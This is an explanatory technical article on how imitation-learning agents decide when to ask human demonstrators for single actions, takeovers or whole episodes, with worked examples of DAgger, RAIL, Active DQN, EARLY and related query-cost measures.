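# Asking human experts for whole demonstrations or for single actions: cost, usefulness and burden on the demonstrator

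## What a learning agent can ask a demonstrator for

Learning from demonstrations is a way of training a robot or computer program (the learner) by showing it what to do instead of writing a rule for every situation. The demonstrator, who shows it correct behaviour, is usually a person who is good at the task, though many experiments use a program instead (a simulated demonstrator). In the simplest arrangement, the demonstrator performs the task a number of times, and the learner trains on the recordings without further help. In other arrangements, the learner also sends the demonstrator requests for help, called queries, while it trains. It can request anything from a single action to a complete run of the task. The choice matters because human experts have limited time and attention, and some kinds of request take up much more of both than others.

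### A vehicle, a goal and some obstacles

*Give Me an Example Like This* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated tasks in which a small vehicle must cross a map to a goal without hitting anything. These tasks illustrate the basic terms. The *state* is the learner's description of the situation at one moment, here four numbers giving the positions of the vehicle and the goal. An *action* is what the vehicle does next, here a velocity along each of the map's two axes. A *policy* is the rule by which the learner or the demonstrator picks an action in each state. An *episode* is one complete attempt, which ends when the vehicle arrives, crashes or uses up 200 steps. The *reward* is a score for each step: −1 for an ordinary step, −1,000 for a crash and 1,000 for coming within one unit of the goal, so a short, safe route scores best.

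A demonstrator who drives the vehicle from a start to the goal provides an *episodic demonstration*, a sequence of states with the demonstrator's action in each. *Behaviour cloning* uses these pairs to learn to predict the action from the state. It needs no reward and works well as long as the vehicle stays close to the recorded routes.

Often the vehicle does not stay close to the demonstrator's path. A competent driver keeps well away from obstacles, so the recordings contain no positions right beside a wall. When the cloned policy turns slightly too late, it comes nearer to the wall than the demonstrator ever did and, with no example to follow, makes a worse mistake. This is *distribution shift*, the difference between the states in the training data and the states the learner meets. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret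 Online Learning*, give the worst case. If a policy errs with probability ε per step in the demonstrator's states, its expected number of errors over an episode of T steps can grow as T²ε, because a first error can come at any step and lead to errors at every later step. With 200 steps and an error probability of one in a thousand, that bound is 40 errors, compared with 0.2 if errors stayed isolated.

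The same researchers saw the effect in two video games. In a kart race, more laps by a human expert did not reduce how often the cloned policy fell off the track, because most of the laps were alike and contained no recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well ahead of an obstacle. The learner would end up pressed against an obstacle, with no examples in its data of how to get free.

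Their remedy was DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on the demonstrator's episodes. It then performs *rollouts*, episodes under its current policy, and the demonstrator supplies the correct action for each state the rollouts reach. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains, and repeats. In the kart game, after 15 rounds with about 1,000 labelled images each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

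In *reinforcement learning with demonstrations*, the agent learns from a reward as well as from the demonstrator. It improves by trial and error, and the demonstrations help it avoid many early mistakes. It usually keeps them in a *replay buffer*, a store of experience from which it repeatedly draws training samples. Because the reward doesn't depend on the demonstrator, the agent can learn to drive better than the demonstrator, which it has no way to do by pure imitation.

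### From one action to a whole episode

People can also teach an agent by grading its behavior. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) separates this evaluative feedback from corrections and demonstrations, which give more direct information about the right policy but depend more on human supervision. The requests compared here are all for corrections or demonstrations, and the first difference between them is length.

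The shortest request is for a single *state-action label*. The learner presents one position on the map (the state), and the demonstrator indicates which way to steer from there (the action) without driving the rest of the route. The demonstrator may see a still picture or a moving vehicle, but the vehicle does not respond to the answer. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) expect people to give worse labels when they are not fully in control, because the machine seems to lag behind their commands. In *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) point out that a teacher who guides a robot's arm by hand to pour water may be unable to give an isolated pair of position and velocity this way.

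In its original form, DAgger asks the demonstrator to label every state in a rollout with the action they would take. This can produce as many state-action pairs as an episodic demonstration, but the learner's policy, not the demonstrator, determines which states are visited, including those reached through its mistakes.

A somewhat longer request is for a few consecutive actions. In *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, by Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues (2018), the learner asks for help when it is uncertain, and a simulated demonstrator supplies five actions in a row, or fewer if the episode ends first. A human demonstrator would take the wheel, see the vehicle respond, and hand back control after five steps, possibly halfway round an obstacle. The learner receives five linked state-action pairs, along with the reward and new state that followed each action. The case for such short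 requests is that good policies tend to agree at critical moments and differ where little is at stake, so most of an episode may not need an expert. But a person who takes over mid-drive needs to know how the vehicle got there. Hou and colleagues object that each switch of control requires resetting the scene to several moments earlier, which takes human time.

In a *takeover*, the demonstrator takes control during a rollout and keeps it until the vehicle is back on course, so the length isn't fixed in advance. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for household robots. While the policy runs, motorised handles move in step with the robot's arms. When an operator touches a grip, they gain control of the whole robot at once, and when they let go, the policy replans from the corrected position. At every moment, the system records the observation, the command carried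 out, the command the policy proposed, and who was in control. In the paper's simulated comparisons, the training scheme with the best final results used the original demonstrations and the stretches under human control, and left out the stretches under the policy's control.

Those stretches are not all good driving, because people react late. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method, *Expert Intervention Learning*, that allows for this delay by marking states as bad from shortly before the takeover until shortly before the driver lets go. The opening seconds of a takeover may therefore show the vehicle where a careful driver would not be. The driver's actions can still be worth copying, because they are the recoveries that ordinary recordings lack.

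When asked for a whole episode, the demonstrator drives from a start to the goal and sees the starting position, the consequences of each turn and the outcome. In the vehicle task, the learner receives up to 200 pairs, all from one consistent driver. After the start, though, the route passes through states that a good driver reaches, so an episode shows how to avoid trouble better than how to recover from it. The learner can still choose where the episode starts. Cakmak and Thomaz imagine a robot that asks, "Can you show pouring from here?", and EARLY, the algorithm of Hou and colleagues, makes the equivalent request for the vehicle. Cakmak and Thomaz also allow for a partial demonstration, in which the robot performs the skill up to some point and the teacher completes it.

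### Who picks the situation

Requests to a demonstrator can differ in length, from a single action to a whole demonstration, and in whether the learner or the demonstrator picks the situation. Comparisons often change both at once. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) contrasts people who steer the robot through the task with people who watch it and label each state it visits. If one group's data trains a better policy, the cause could be the unbroken control or the selection of states, and the comparison alone is not enough to determine which.

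Takeovers show the difference most clearly, because either the person or the learner can initiate the same stretch of human driving. In Kelly and colleagues' method, the person decides when to step in. In *LazyDAgger*, by Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), the learner requests help when it predicts that its action would differ too much from the demonstrator's. They object to human-initiated takeovers because somebody has to watch all the time and guess how the robot will behave after getting control back. Learner-initiated takeovers free the person to do other work, but they depend on the learner detecting its own errors, and a vehicle that is confidently wrong will not request help.

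Every length can go with either chooser:

| Length of request | The learner, or its rollout, picks the situation | The demonstrator picks the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Single label | DAgger: a label for each state the rollout reaches | A person watching a rollout corrects one action |
| A few actions | The five-action queries of Chen and colleagues | A person nudges the vehicle for a moment |
| Takeover | The calls for help of Hoque and colleagues | The takeovers of Kelly and colleagues and Ai and colleagues |
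| Whole episode | EARLY: an episode from a start the learner names | Ordinary recordings from starts the person prefers |

### What a request costs

The numbers of queries, labelled steps and demonstrated episodes are convenient units of cost because they come straight from the training log, but they can mislead. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, correct for one distortion with a *cost ratio* C, the cost of one interactively requested label divided by the cost of one state-action pair from a recorded episode. They expect C to be at least 1, and add that a short corrective segment may cost less than separate labels for the same states.

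Interruptions add to the demonstrator's burden. Hoque and colleagues define this burden as the number of switches of control multiplied by the delay per switch, plus the number of actions performed. Ten takeovers of two actions and two takeovers of ten actions both require 20 actions. But if each switch takes as long as ten actions, and every takeover needs one switch in and one out, the burden is equivalent to the time taken by 220 actions for the short takeovers and 60 for the long ones.

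Minutes of human time measure the cost more directly. *Back to Reality for Imitation Learning* (Johns, 2021) distinguishes clock time, the total time until the robot has learned the task, from human time, the part a person spends supervising. Of the 19 papers Johns reviewed from a 2020 robot-learning conference, none reported success as a function of either. Some later studies timed their participants, but researchers still have to choose what to count. Ai and colleagues report the number, share and duration of takeovers, and acknowledge that operators kept supervising the robot between takeovers. In its simulated driving tests, *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) counts every training step toward the human cost of a method that needs constant monitoring, but only the steps on which the expert acts for a method that sends requests.

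Researchers measure strain, which minutes do not capture, with questionnaires such as NASA-TLX, a standard measure of perceived workload with separate scales for mental demand, time pressure and other burdens. The last common unit is *environment steps*, the actions carried out in the task while the learner trains. In a simulator, these steps require little more than computing. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that attempts on a real robot use up time, equipment and energy, and often need a person to supervise or to reset the scene.

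An invented example shows how much a comparison between methods depends on the unit. Two methods bring the vehicle to the same success rate. One asks for single labels, and the demonstrator takes 12 seconds to assess each situation and answer. The other asks for whole episodes of 100 steps, and each episode takes 30 seconds, including set-up.

| Unit | Single labels | Whole episodes |
|---|---|---|
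| Queries | 300 | 12 |
| Labelled steps | 300 | 1,200 |
| Environment steps driven by the learner | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Human minutes spent answering | 60 | 6 |

Asking for single labels requires fewer labelled steps and environment steps, while asking for whole episodes requires fewer queries and human minutes. The result in minutes depends on the 12 seconds the demonstrator takes to answer each single-label query. A recorded step takes 0.3 seconds of the demonstrator's time, so C, the ratio of the two times, is 40. Since the label method needs a quarter as many labelled steps, it would take fewer minutes if C fell below 4, which means the demonstrator would have to answer in under 1.2 seconds.

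A real vehicle might move at five steps per second and stop for each answer, and the demonstrator might have to stay beside it throughout in case a request comes. The human time would then rise to about 193 minutes for single labels and 206 for whole episodes, so single labels would again take less.

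## How an agent decides when to ask for single actions

Asking for single labels saves a demonstrator's time only if the learner needs few of them, so it has to ask in states where the answer makes a difference. It makes no difference in many states, such as on an open stretch of the vehicle's map, where two good drivers may steer differently and both arrive safely. At the entrance to a narrow gap, however, nearly every good driver steers the same way, and any other choice ends in a crash. Chen and colleagues observed this pattern in videos of trained agents and base their case for short requests on it.

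The learner must use its half-trained policy, the labels collected so far and the states it has visited to estimate where a label would help. It has no good policies to compare, and even if it did, their disagreements wouldn't reveal the critical states, because good policies disagree mainly where the choice is unimportant.

### The reduction to ordinary active learning

*Active learning* is an established machine learning approach to a simpler version of this problem. The learner sees many unlabelled examples and picks the ones a person should label. Suppose the correct push on a cart depends only on whether the pole standing on it leans past some unknown angle. If the learner gets labels for random angles, it needs roughly 1,000 to reduce its error to one in a thousand. If it picks the angles itself, it needs about ten, because each label can halve the range in which the unknown angle could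 lie. More generally, when the learner can represent the correct rule, the number of labels needed for an error rate ε grows like 1/ε with random examples, and often only like log(1/ε) with chosen ones.

In *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012) set out to bring this saving to imitation learning. Their learner can show the expert any state and receive the correct action. It can also run its own policies in a simulator, which returns the states visited but no reward.

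The main difficulty is that active learning needs unlabelled examples from the relevant situations. In imitation learning, these are the states the expert would visit, which the learner doesn't know. To find one state that the expert reaches at step 50, the learner would have to ask for the expert's action at every step on the way. If it instead treats all states as equally likely, it asks useless questions. In a bicycle-balancing task, for example, it asks what to do when the bicycle is already falling and no action can save it, and a human expert would soon see that answering is a waste of effort.

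Judah and colleagues' solution, RAIL, asks about states the learner visits. It starts by running an arbitrary policy in the simulator. An active-learning algorithm picks states from those runs to ask the expert about, and the learner trains a new policy on the answers. RAIL then repeats the process with the new policy. After one round, the policy mostly matches the expert on the first step of an episode; after two rounds, it mostly matches on the first two steps, and so on. The states it visits therefore come to resemble those the expert visits.

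The guarantee limits *regret*, the total reward the learner loses relative to the expert over an episode of T steps, with at most one point of reward per step. If every round reaches an error rate of ε, the regret after T rounds is at most εT³. The bound for behaviour cloning is εT², so RAIL needs more accurate training for the same guarantee. It can still need far fewer labels, because choosing which examples to label greatly reduces the number needed to reach a given accuracy. Leaving out constants, keeping the regret below r takes about T·log(T³/r) labels with RAIL and T·(T²/r) with cloning. (Judah and colleagues also print a logarithm in the cloning formula, which appears to be a mistake, since it contradicts the 1/ε rate they start from.) For 200 steps and a regret of one point, that is about 4,600 labels with RAIL and 8 million with cloning.

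The gap overstates how many expert steps a learner needs when it asks for whole episodes. To keep its examples independent, the analysis of cloning may use only one state from each expert run but counts every step, whereas a real learner trains on all of them. The saving from asking for single actions also depends on the learner being able to represent the expert's policy, at least approximately.

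For practical use, Judah and colleagues have the learner ask one question per round and keep all earlier answers. The learner trains five policies on random resamples of its labels and runs each one in the simulator. It scores every state reached by multiplying how much the five policies disagree about the action by how common such states are, then asks the expert about the state with the highest score. In a cart-pole task, this method reached optimal performance after 30 to 35 questions, while a learner that received labels in order along the expert's run needed about 100 to come close. In a battle game, the first ten labels along the expert's run helped a great deal, but later ones hardly helped. When the researchers removed the weighting for common states, performance fell in cart-pole and bicycle balancing.

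### Active DQN: deciding on the spot

RAIL can search a pool of simulated states before asking the expert anything. An agent in the middle of an episode meets one state at a time and has to decide immediately whether to ask, usually by comparing a measure of uncertainty with a threshold. Because the threshold is hard to set, an older method called confidence-based autonomy adjusts it automatically. Judah and colleagues also tested this method, and in cart-pole it became confident too early, stopped asking and never reached the best performance.

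Chen and colleagues' Active DQN builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement learner that estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in state s. This value is the expected total future reward after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. Before each action, Active DQN calculates how uncertain these estimates are in one of two ways.

The first version uses a network with K separate outputs, or *heads*. Each head starts from different random parameters and makes its own estimate of every value. Chen and colleagues used ten. The method turns each head's values into action probabilities:

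πₖ(a|s) = exp Qₖ(s, a) / Σₐ′ exp Qₖ(s, a′)

It then computes the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between the heads:

U = H((1/K) Σₖ πₖ) − (1/K) Σₖ H(πₖ)

Here H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) ln π(a) is the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly over the actions. The first term is the entropy of the heads' average, and the second is the average entropy of the individual heads. The difference is large only when the heads have clear but conflicting preferences.

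Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two heads and two actions. In one state, the heads give the values (1, 0) and (0, 1). In another, they give (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). The calculation runs as follows:

| | Heads (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Heads (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from the first head | 0.731, 0.269 | 0.525, 0.475 |
| Probabilities from the second head | 0.269, 0.731 | 0.475, 0.525 |
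| Entropy of the average | 0.6931 | 0.6931 |
| Average entropy of the heads | 0.5822 | 0.6919 |
| Divergence U | 0.1109 | 0.0012 |

If each head voted for its highest-rated action, the vote would split one to one in both states, and they would look equally uncertain. The divergence, however, is almost 90 times larger in the first state, where the heads predict that the choice matters. The method therefore avoids asking in states where the policies differ but the choice matters little.

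The result depends on the scale of the rewards. If every value in the example were 100 times larger, both divergences would be close to their maximum of 0.693, and the measure would barely distinguish the two states.

The second version uses a *noisy network*, which adds random noise to the weights of its last layer and learns how much noise each weight should have. Its uncertainty is the variance this noise causes in the value of the action the agent is about to take:

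U = φ(s)ᵀ Σ φ(s) + σ²

The vector φ(s) contains the features that the earlier layers compute from the state, Σ is a diagonal matrix of the noise variances of the weights for that action, and σ² is the noise variance of the constant term. In an invented example with features of 1 and 2, weight variances of 0.01 and 0.09, and a constant-term variance of 0.01, U is 0.01 + 4 × 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.38. Unlike the divergence, U does not compare the action with the alternatives, so it can be high in a state where every action is equally good and the agent is unsure only how good they are.

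Neither measure has a natural cut-off, and typical values change as training proceeds. Active DQN therefore ranks the current uncertainty against the values from recent steps, and the agent asks if it ranks high enough. Chen and colleagues describe the setting for this rank ambiguously, but the values they tried, from 0.05 to 0.5, make most sense as the largest share of recent steps that can be more uncertain than the current one. At 0.1, the agent would ask when the current state is in the most uncertain tenth. Because the rule uses ranks, it needs no advance knowledge of the task. But some states always rank highest, so even a competent agent keeps asking until its budget of demonstrated steps runs out.

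When the agent asks, the demonstrator's actions go into the replay buffer, and training on them adds a penalty unless the value of the demonstrated action exceeds that of every other action by a fixed margin. Each query in the experiments brought five actions in a row, so the agent was not strictly asking for single actions. The uncertainty rule selected only the first of the five states, and the demonstrator's driving led to the rest. With simulated demonstrators, the agent usually needed fewer training steps under this rule than when it asked at random.

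### Measuring how unfamiliar a state is

Disagreement about actions may arise because the learner lacks data or because the state allows several good actions. More labels fix only the lack of data, so a learner that asks whenever there is disagreement can keep asking in states it already handles well. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) therefore ignores the actions and measures how far a state is from those the expert has already labelled, using the distance to the fifth-nearest one.

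The learner sets the threshold with *conformal prediction*, a way of choosing cut-offs from ranked calibration data. Before interactive training starts, it runs its cloned policy, calculates the distance for every state it visits and sorts the results. The user chooses a target query rate α, and the threshold is set so that about a share α of these states have a larger distance. With 999 states and α = 0.93, the threshold is the 70th smallest distance. The learner then completes whole episodes on its own before sending the expert every state beyond the threshold, so nobody has to take control in real time.

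A query rate of 93% saves little, but it applies only to the starting policy and data. As labels accumulate, more of the visited states have labelled neighbours, and the learner asks less often. For this reason Firouzkouhi and colleagues never recalculate the threshold. When they tried recalculating it periodically, the query rate largely stopped falling, because the new threshold always marked a similar share of current states as unfamiliar. The formal guarantee behind α assumes that calibration states and later states are statistically interchangeable. Once the policy changes, that assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds, though α is still useful for adjusting how often the learner asks.

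The researchers compared the method with DAgger, which asks about every state, and with two selective methods. EnsembleDAgger asks when several trained policies disagree, and ThriftyDAgger asks when a state looks either novel or risky, at a rate the user sets. The experts were trained programs. The table gives the total number of queries over training runs of equal length, averaged over 25 runs per task:

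| Simulated task | Queries as a share of DAgger's | Queries as a share of the most economical earlier method's |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 3.4% | 34.7% (ThriftyDAgger) |
| Pushing an object with a robot arm | 28.3% | 52.2% (EnsembleDAgger) |
| Hopping on one leg | 36.7% | 132.9% (ThriftyDAgger) |

Much of the saving in queries comes after the learner has mastered the task. In the pendulum runs that started with 1,000 labelled states, the new method made 254 queries in total and ThriftyDAgger made 1,843. Before the learner first matched the expert, however, the new method made 164 queries and ThriftyDAgger made 175, so someone who could tell when to stop training would gain little from the new method in those runs.

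The hopping task shows a weakness of the signal, which is that a familiar state isn't necessarily safe. The expert itself usually falls after a few hops, so its data include states on the way to a fall. Distance also doesn't measure whether the choice of action matters, which was the original reason for asking about single states. Firouzkouhi and colleagues suggest adding information about actions in future work.

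### Adjusting the threshold to the teacher's answers

The teacher's answers help show whether the robot needed to ask. In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), the robot shows the teacher what it plans to do when it asks. The teacher can approve the plan, reject it and give the right action, or point out that the plan would have been correct for a different instruction. Each action is a whole skill with its settings, such as where to pick up a bolt and where to insert it, because a person couldn't check plans many times a second.

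The robot asks for an action when the uncertainty of its policy's prediction exceeds a threshold. The user chooses a target for the threshold, such as a *sensitivity* of 90%, which means that the robot asks in 90% of the cases where its own plan would have failed. The method uses recent answers to estimate how the chance of failure rises with uncertainty, then sets the threshold to match the target. It has no answers for the cases where the robot didn't ask, so it fills them in with guesses drawn from the same estimate. The robot also occasionally asks at random, to check plans with low uncertainty.

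These random questions also catch some failures, so the threshold can catch less than the target share. If the robot asks at random 20% of the time and the target is 90%, the threshold has to catch only 87.5% of failures, since 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.9. In a test on images of handwritten digits, with random questions 10% of the time and a target of 90%, the method had a sensitivity of 89.9%, compared with 62.8% without the filled-in cases.

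Luijkx and colleagues report that the complete system needed fewer demonstrated actions than ThriftyDAgger, SafeDAgger (which asks when it predicts a large deviation from the expert) and a stripped-down version of their own method. They chart the results for four simulated tabletop tasks but give no single percentage. The stripped-down version used the same threshold rule, so worse timing can't explain why it needed more demonstrations. The complete system's saving over that version came largely from turning approved and reinterpreted plans into training data. This comparison is a good reason to treat the timing of queries and the weighting of the resulting data as separate choices, as the survey *Physical AI* does.

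How much effort this saves depends on how much effort an approval takes. In an engine-assembly task on a real robot, approving a plan took 3.7 seconds on average and demonstrating the right action took 7.0. Once the researchers included resetting the scene, computing the plan and moving the arm, the totals were about 37 and 40 seconds. If every kind of answer is counted as equal effort, ASkDAgger required the most total effort in the simulated tasks, although it still did better with objects it had not been trained to handle.

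### Predicting when an expert would step in

With the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism, from *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, the learner asks the expert to take over rather than label an action. The method learns to predict when a watching expert would intervene. During the first two episodes, the expert monitors the learner and corrects it. The method then trains a function to output −1 for the expert's action in a state and +1 for the learner's action if the two differ by more than a set tolerance. A further training term spreads high scores back to the states that lead to a disagreement, so the learner can ask for help before it makes the mistake.

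The learner asks when its intended action scores in the top 5% of scores for states it has visited on its own, and it updates this threshold during training. The expert keeps control until the learner and expert would act almost alike. In a simple driving test with traffic cones and a roadblock, the learner stopped asking after 4,000 steps, while ThriftyDAgger still asked near the obstacles. This seems to conflict with Firouzkouhi and colleagues' finding that an updated threshold keeps the query rate up. The requests may have stopped because the comparison includes states from early training, and a learner that no longer gets into trouble scores low against them.

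The main tests used trained programs as experts and allowed at most 2,000 steps of expert involvement. In simulated driving, the learner reached the destination in 82% of test episodes, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 60% for EnsembleDAgger. It used about 1,900 expert steps and they used 2,000, so its advantage came from learning more per step. In a grid world with rooms and doors, it succeeded in 63% of episodes after 400 expert steps, compared with 42% for ThriftyDAgger after 2,000.

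### Signals from outside the policy

All these rules except the distance measure depend on the current policy, so their signals shift with every update. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) instead uses a separate, pretrained model that estimates from camera images and a written instruction how much of the task is complete. The robot asks when this estimate drops sharply, as when an object slips from the gripper, or when it stops rising for a longer period. With the best settings for each of four simulated tasks, the method separated failed from successful runs with a balanced accuracy of at least 96%, higher than any of the five methods compared with it. Tests on a real robot then used one fixed setting for four tasks. A drawback of the method is that it responds only once trouble is visible.

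An agent can also consider whether an answer is likely to help. *When and What to Teach* (2026) describes a rule for software agents that operate websites. The rule uses past outcomes to estimate whether the teacher could fix the current failure. If the teacher couldn't, the query would be wasted, however uncertain the agent is.

*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts when the robot asks for help based on the expert's first actions. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the request came too late, and the method lowers its threshold for later episodes. If the robot would have made the same opening moves as the expert, the request came too early, and the method raises the threshold. The expert then finishes the episode, so an early request fills the recording with actions the robot could already perform, while a late one can miss part of what the robot needed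 to learn.

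## How an agent decides when to ask for a whole episode, and which one

When a learner asks for a whole episode, the demonstrator's route determines which states get labels. The learner can usually choose only whether to ask and where the episode starts. To make these choices, it needs to judge whole episodes rather than single states, either by scoring a complete rollout or by predicting, from the start alone, how an episode will go or what it would teach.

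### EARLY: scoring complete rollouts

EARLY, the algorithm of Hou and colleagues, scores each rollout by how poorly the learner predicted it. The underlying learner is *soft actor-critic*, a reinforcement learning method for continuous actions such as the vehicle's velocity. Like DQN, it estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After each step, it can compare this estimate with the reward it received and its estimate for the next step. The difference is the *temporal-difference error*:

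δₜ = rₜ + Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

The score u of an episode with T steps is the average size of these errors, ignoring their signs:

u = (1/T) Σₜ |δₜ|

Suppose the learner gives its actions in a three-step rollout the values 900, 905 and 890. The first two errors are −1 + 905 − 900 = 4 and −1 + 890 − 905 = −16. If the vehicle then reaches the goal, the last error is 1,000 − 890 = 110, and the score is about 43. If it crashes, the last error is −1,000 − 890 = −1,890, and the score is about 637.

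EARLY repeats these steps:

1. The learner runs an episode from a random start, training as it goes, and calculates the score.
2. It adds the start and the score to a history of the previous 20 episodes.
3. It ranks the new score against the other 20. A setting called the query ratio determines how high the score must rank. At 0.35, it has to be among the top 7 of the 21.
4. If the score ranks high enough and the budget of 60 demonstrations isn't used up, the learner finds the highest score in the history and asks for an episode from that start.
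5. The demonstration goes into a replay buffer of its own, which supplies half of every training batch.
6. The oldest episode drops out of the history.

The learner therefore uses its newest rollout to decide when to ask and its whole history to decide what to ask for. The invented example below uses a history of only five earlier episodes and a query ratio of 0.4, so a new score must be among the top two of six for the learner to ask.

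| Episode | Start position | Score | Score to beat | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 40 | – | None (history not full) |
| 2 | 7.5 | 310 | – | None (history not full) |
| 3 | 4.0 | 55 | – | None (history not full) |
| 4 | 9.0 | 120 | – | None (history not full) |
| 5 | 3.0 | 35 | – | None (history not full) |
| 6 | 5.5 | 150 | 120 | Episode from 7.5 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 180 | 150 | Episode from 7.5 |
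| 8 | 6.0 | 45 | 120 | None |

After episode 7, the agent requests a second demonstration from the same start because the published pseudo-code neither removes a start after a demonstration nor recalculates its score. With the full history of 20, a start with a very high score could receive about seven of the 60 demonstrations before it drops out of the history.

### Whether the score shows a need for help

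The argument for the score is that a large error points to something the learner doesn't know yet. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) trains agents to seek out large errors for this reason. According to the paper, the argument is strongest in deterministic environments, where the same action always has the same result.

Hou and colleagues took their measure from *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors* (2013), where Gehring and Precup used it for the opposite purpose, to steer the agent away from actions with large errors, because they treated unpredictable states as unsafe. They also point out that if rewards or movements are partly random, the average absolute error never falls to zero, and more data from those states is wasted. The vehicle tasks have no random rewards, but on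 a real robot with slipping wheels, EARLY could keep asking about the least predictable starts after the learner had learned all it could about them.

Even without randomness, the size of the temporal-difference errors is a weak guide to how wrong the value estimates are. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) proved that the error in a state's value is the discounted sum of the signed Bellman errors (expected temporal-difference errors) that follow it. These errors therefore add up when they have the same sign and cancel when they don't.

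EARLY can ask about the route whose starting value is more accurate. For example, two routes might each have 200 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, so that each error counts 1% less than the one before. If every error on the first route is +1, its EARLY score is 1, but its starting value is off by about 87. If the errors on the second route alternate between +50 and −50, its score is 50, but its starting value is off by only about 22. EARLY would ask about the second route. Fujimoto and colleagues show that with this discount, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

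A learner can estimate values accurately and still drive badly, because the values describe its current policy, including its mistakes. If the vehicle hits the same wall every time it starts from a certain place, the learner will come to predict the crash, and the score will fall towards zero. The learner then has no reason to ask for a demonstration from that place. Conversely, a learner that has just found a better route may score high for a while because its predictions still reflect the old one.

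Averaging over the episode also distorts the score, making EARLY less sensitive to trouble at the end of a long route. An unexpected crash that produces an error of 1,890 adds 630 to the score of a three-step episode but less than 10 to that of a 190-step episode. The printed formula also omits the discount factor that the learner uses in training. If the program omits it too, a perfectly trained learner with a discount of 0.99 would still have errors of about 9 wherever the next value is 900.

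These objections show how the score can fail, but not how often it does. EARLY learned the vehicle tasks faster than the four methods Hou and colleagues compared it with, but none of the four was the same learner asking for episodes from random starts. The comparison therefore can't show how much the score contributed to the faster learning.

### What the start leaves out

EARLY could in principle describe an episode by any set of features, but Hou and colleagues use only its first state. This keeps the request easy to understand. It also keeps the learner's policy from affecting which first states enter the history, since the task sets them at random.

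The starting point doesn't show where on the route the errors occurred. If the vehicle has trouble only at a narrow gap near the goal, the demonstrator still has to drive the whole route to get there. The demonstrator may also pass an obstacle on the other side and never reach the states that caused the high score. The demonstration teaches the learner an alternative route, which may be useful, but it doesn't resolve the uncertainty that led to the request.

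Hou and colleagues also assume that the demonstration begins exactly where the learner asked, which a simulator can guarantee by placing the vehicle there. If the learner asked for an episode with a richer feature, such as passing close to a certain obstacle, a person might not manage to produce it. Hou and colleagues suggest that a more general method should also consider how likely the demonstrator is to produce the requested episode. They add that most other features would depend on the learner's policy, so a learner stuck repeating poor behaviour would encounter only a narrow range of them and could waste its requests.

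The query ratio was 0.35, 0.4 and 0.55 for the three vehicle tasks, from easiest to hardest. With these values, the learner asks when its score is in the top 7, 8 or 11 of 21. If scores rose and fell at random, it would use up its 60 demonstrations in about 180, 158 or 115 episodes once the history was full. The ratio largely controls how quickly the learner uses up its demonstrations. Hou and colleagues give no rule for choosing it, and trying several values on a new task would require more demonstrations. Since the rule uses ranks, the learner also keeps asking after it has mastered the task if any demonstrations remain, as Active DQN does. A follow-up, *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), addresses the order and difficulty of the requests.

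### Weighing a demonstration against a failure

A fixed budget for demonstrations doesn't include the human effort needed when the learner acts without asking and fails. On a real robot, somebody has to free the robot or pick up what it dropped. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) counts both this effort and the effort of demonstrating when deciding whether to ask. The task sets the start of each episode, and the system chooses whether a person, the learner's current policy or, in some tests, a pre-programmed controller will control the robot from there.

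A demonstration costs c_d and a failure costs c_f. For an autonomous controller, the system estimates the cost of the coming episode as

(1 − p − ασ) · c_f

Here p is the predicted probability of success from this start, σ is the standard deviation of that prediction, and α sets how optimistic the system is when it is unsure. For a person, the system adds the demonstration cost c_d, which is the whole cost because Rigter and colleagues assume that the person always succeeds. The system then picks the option with the lowest cost. When choosing between the learner and a person, it asks the person for a demonstration if p + ασ is below 1 − c_d/c_f. With their usual costs of c_d = 1 for a demonstration and c_f = 5 for a failure, this limit is 0.8.

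To predict success, the system labels every state in a finished episode with that episode's outcome. It estimates the probability of success from a new start using these labels, giving nearby states more weight than distant ones. For the learner's policy, it uses only the last 50 episodes because the policy changes during training. Before the system has any evidence, p is 0.8 and σ is 0.35, so with α = 1, p + ασ is 1.15 and the robot tries by itself. A single failure recorded at nearly the same state reduces p to about 0.19 and σ to 0.26. The estimated cost of another attempt is then about 2.8, so the system asks for a demonstration.

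An uncertain prediction makes the robot more likely to try alone, because the attempt will show how good its policy is. This is the opposite of the effect uncertainty has in EARLY. If a person has controlled the robot in most of the recent episodes, the learner's old results expire, the uncertainty σ rises, and the robot becomes more likely to try alone again.

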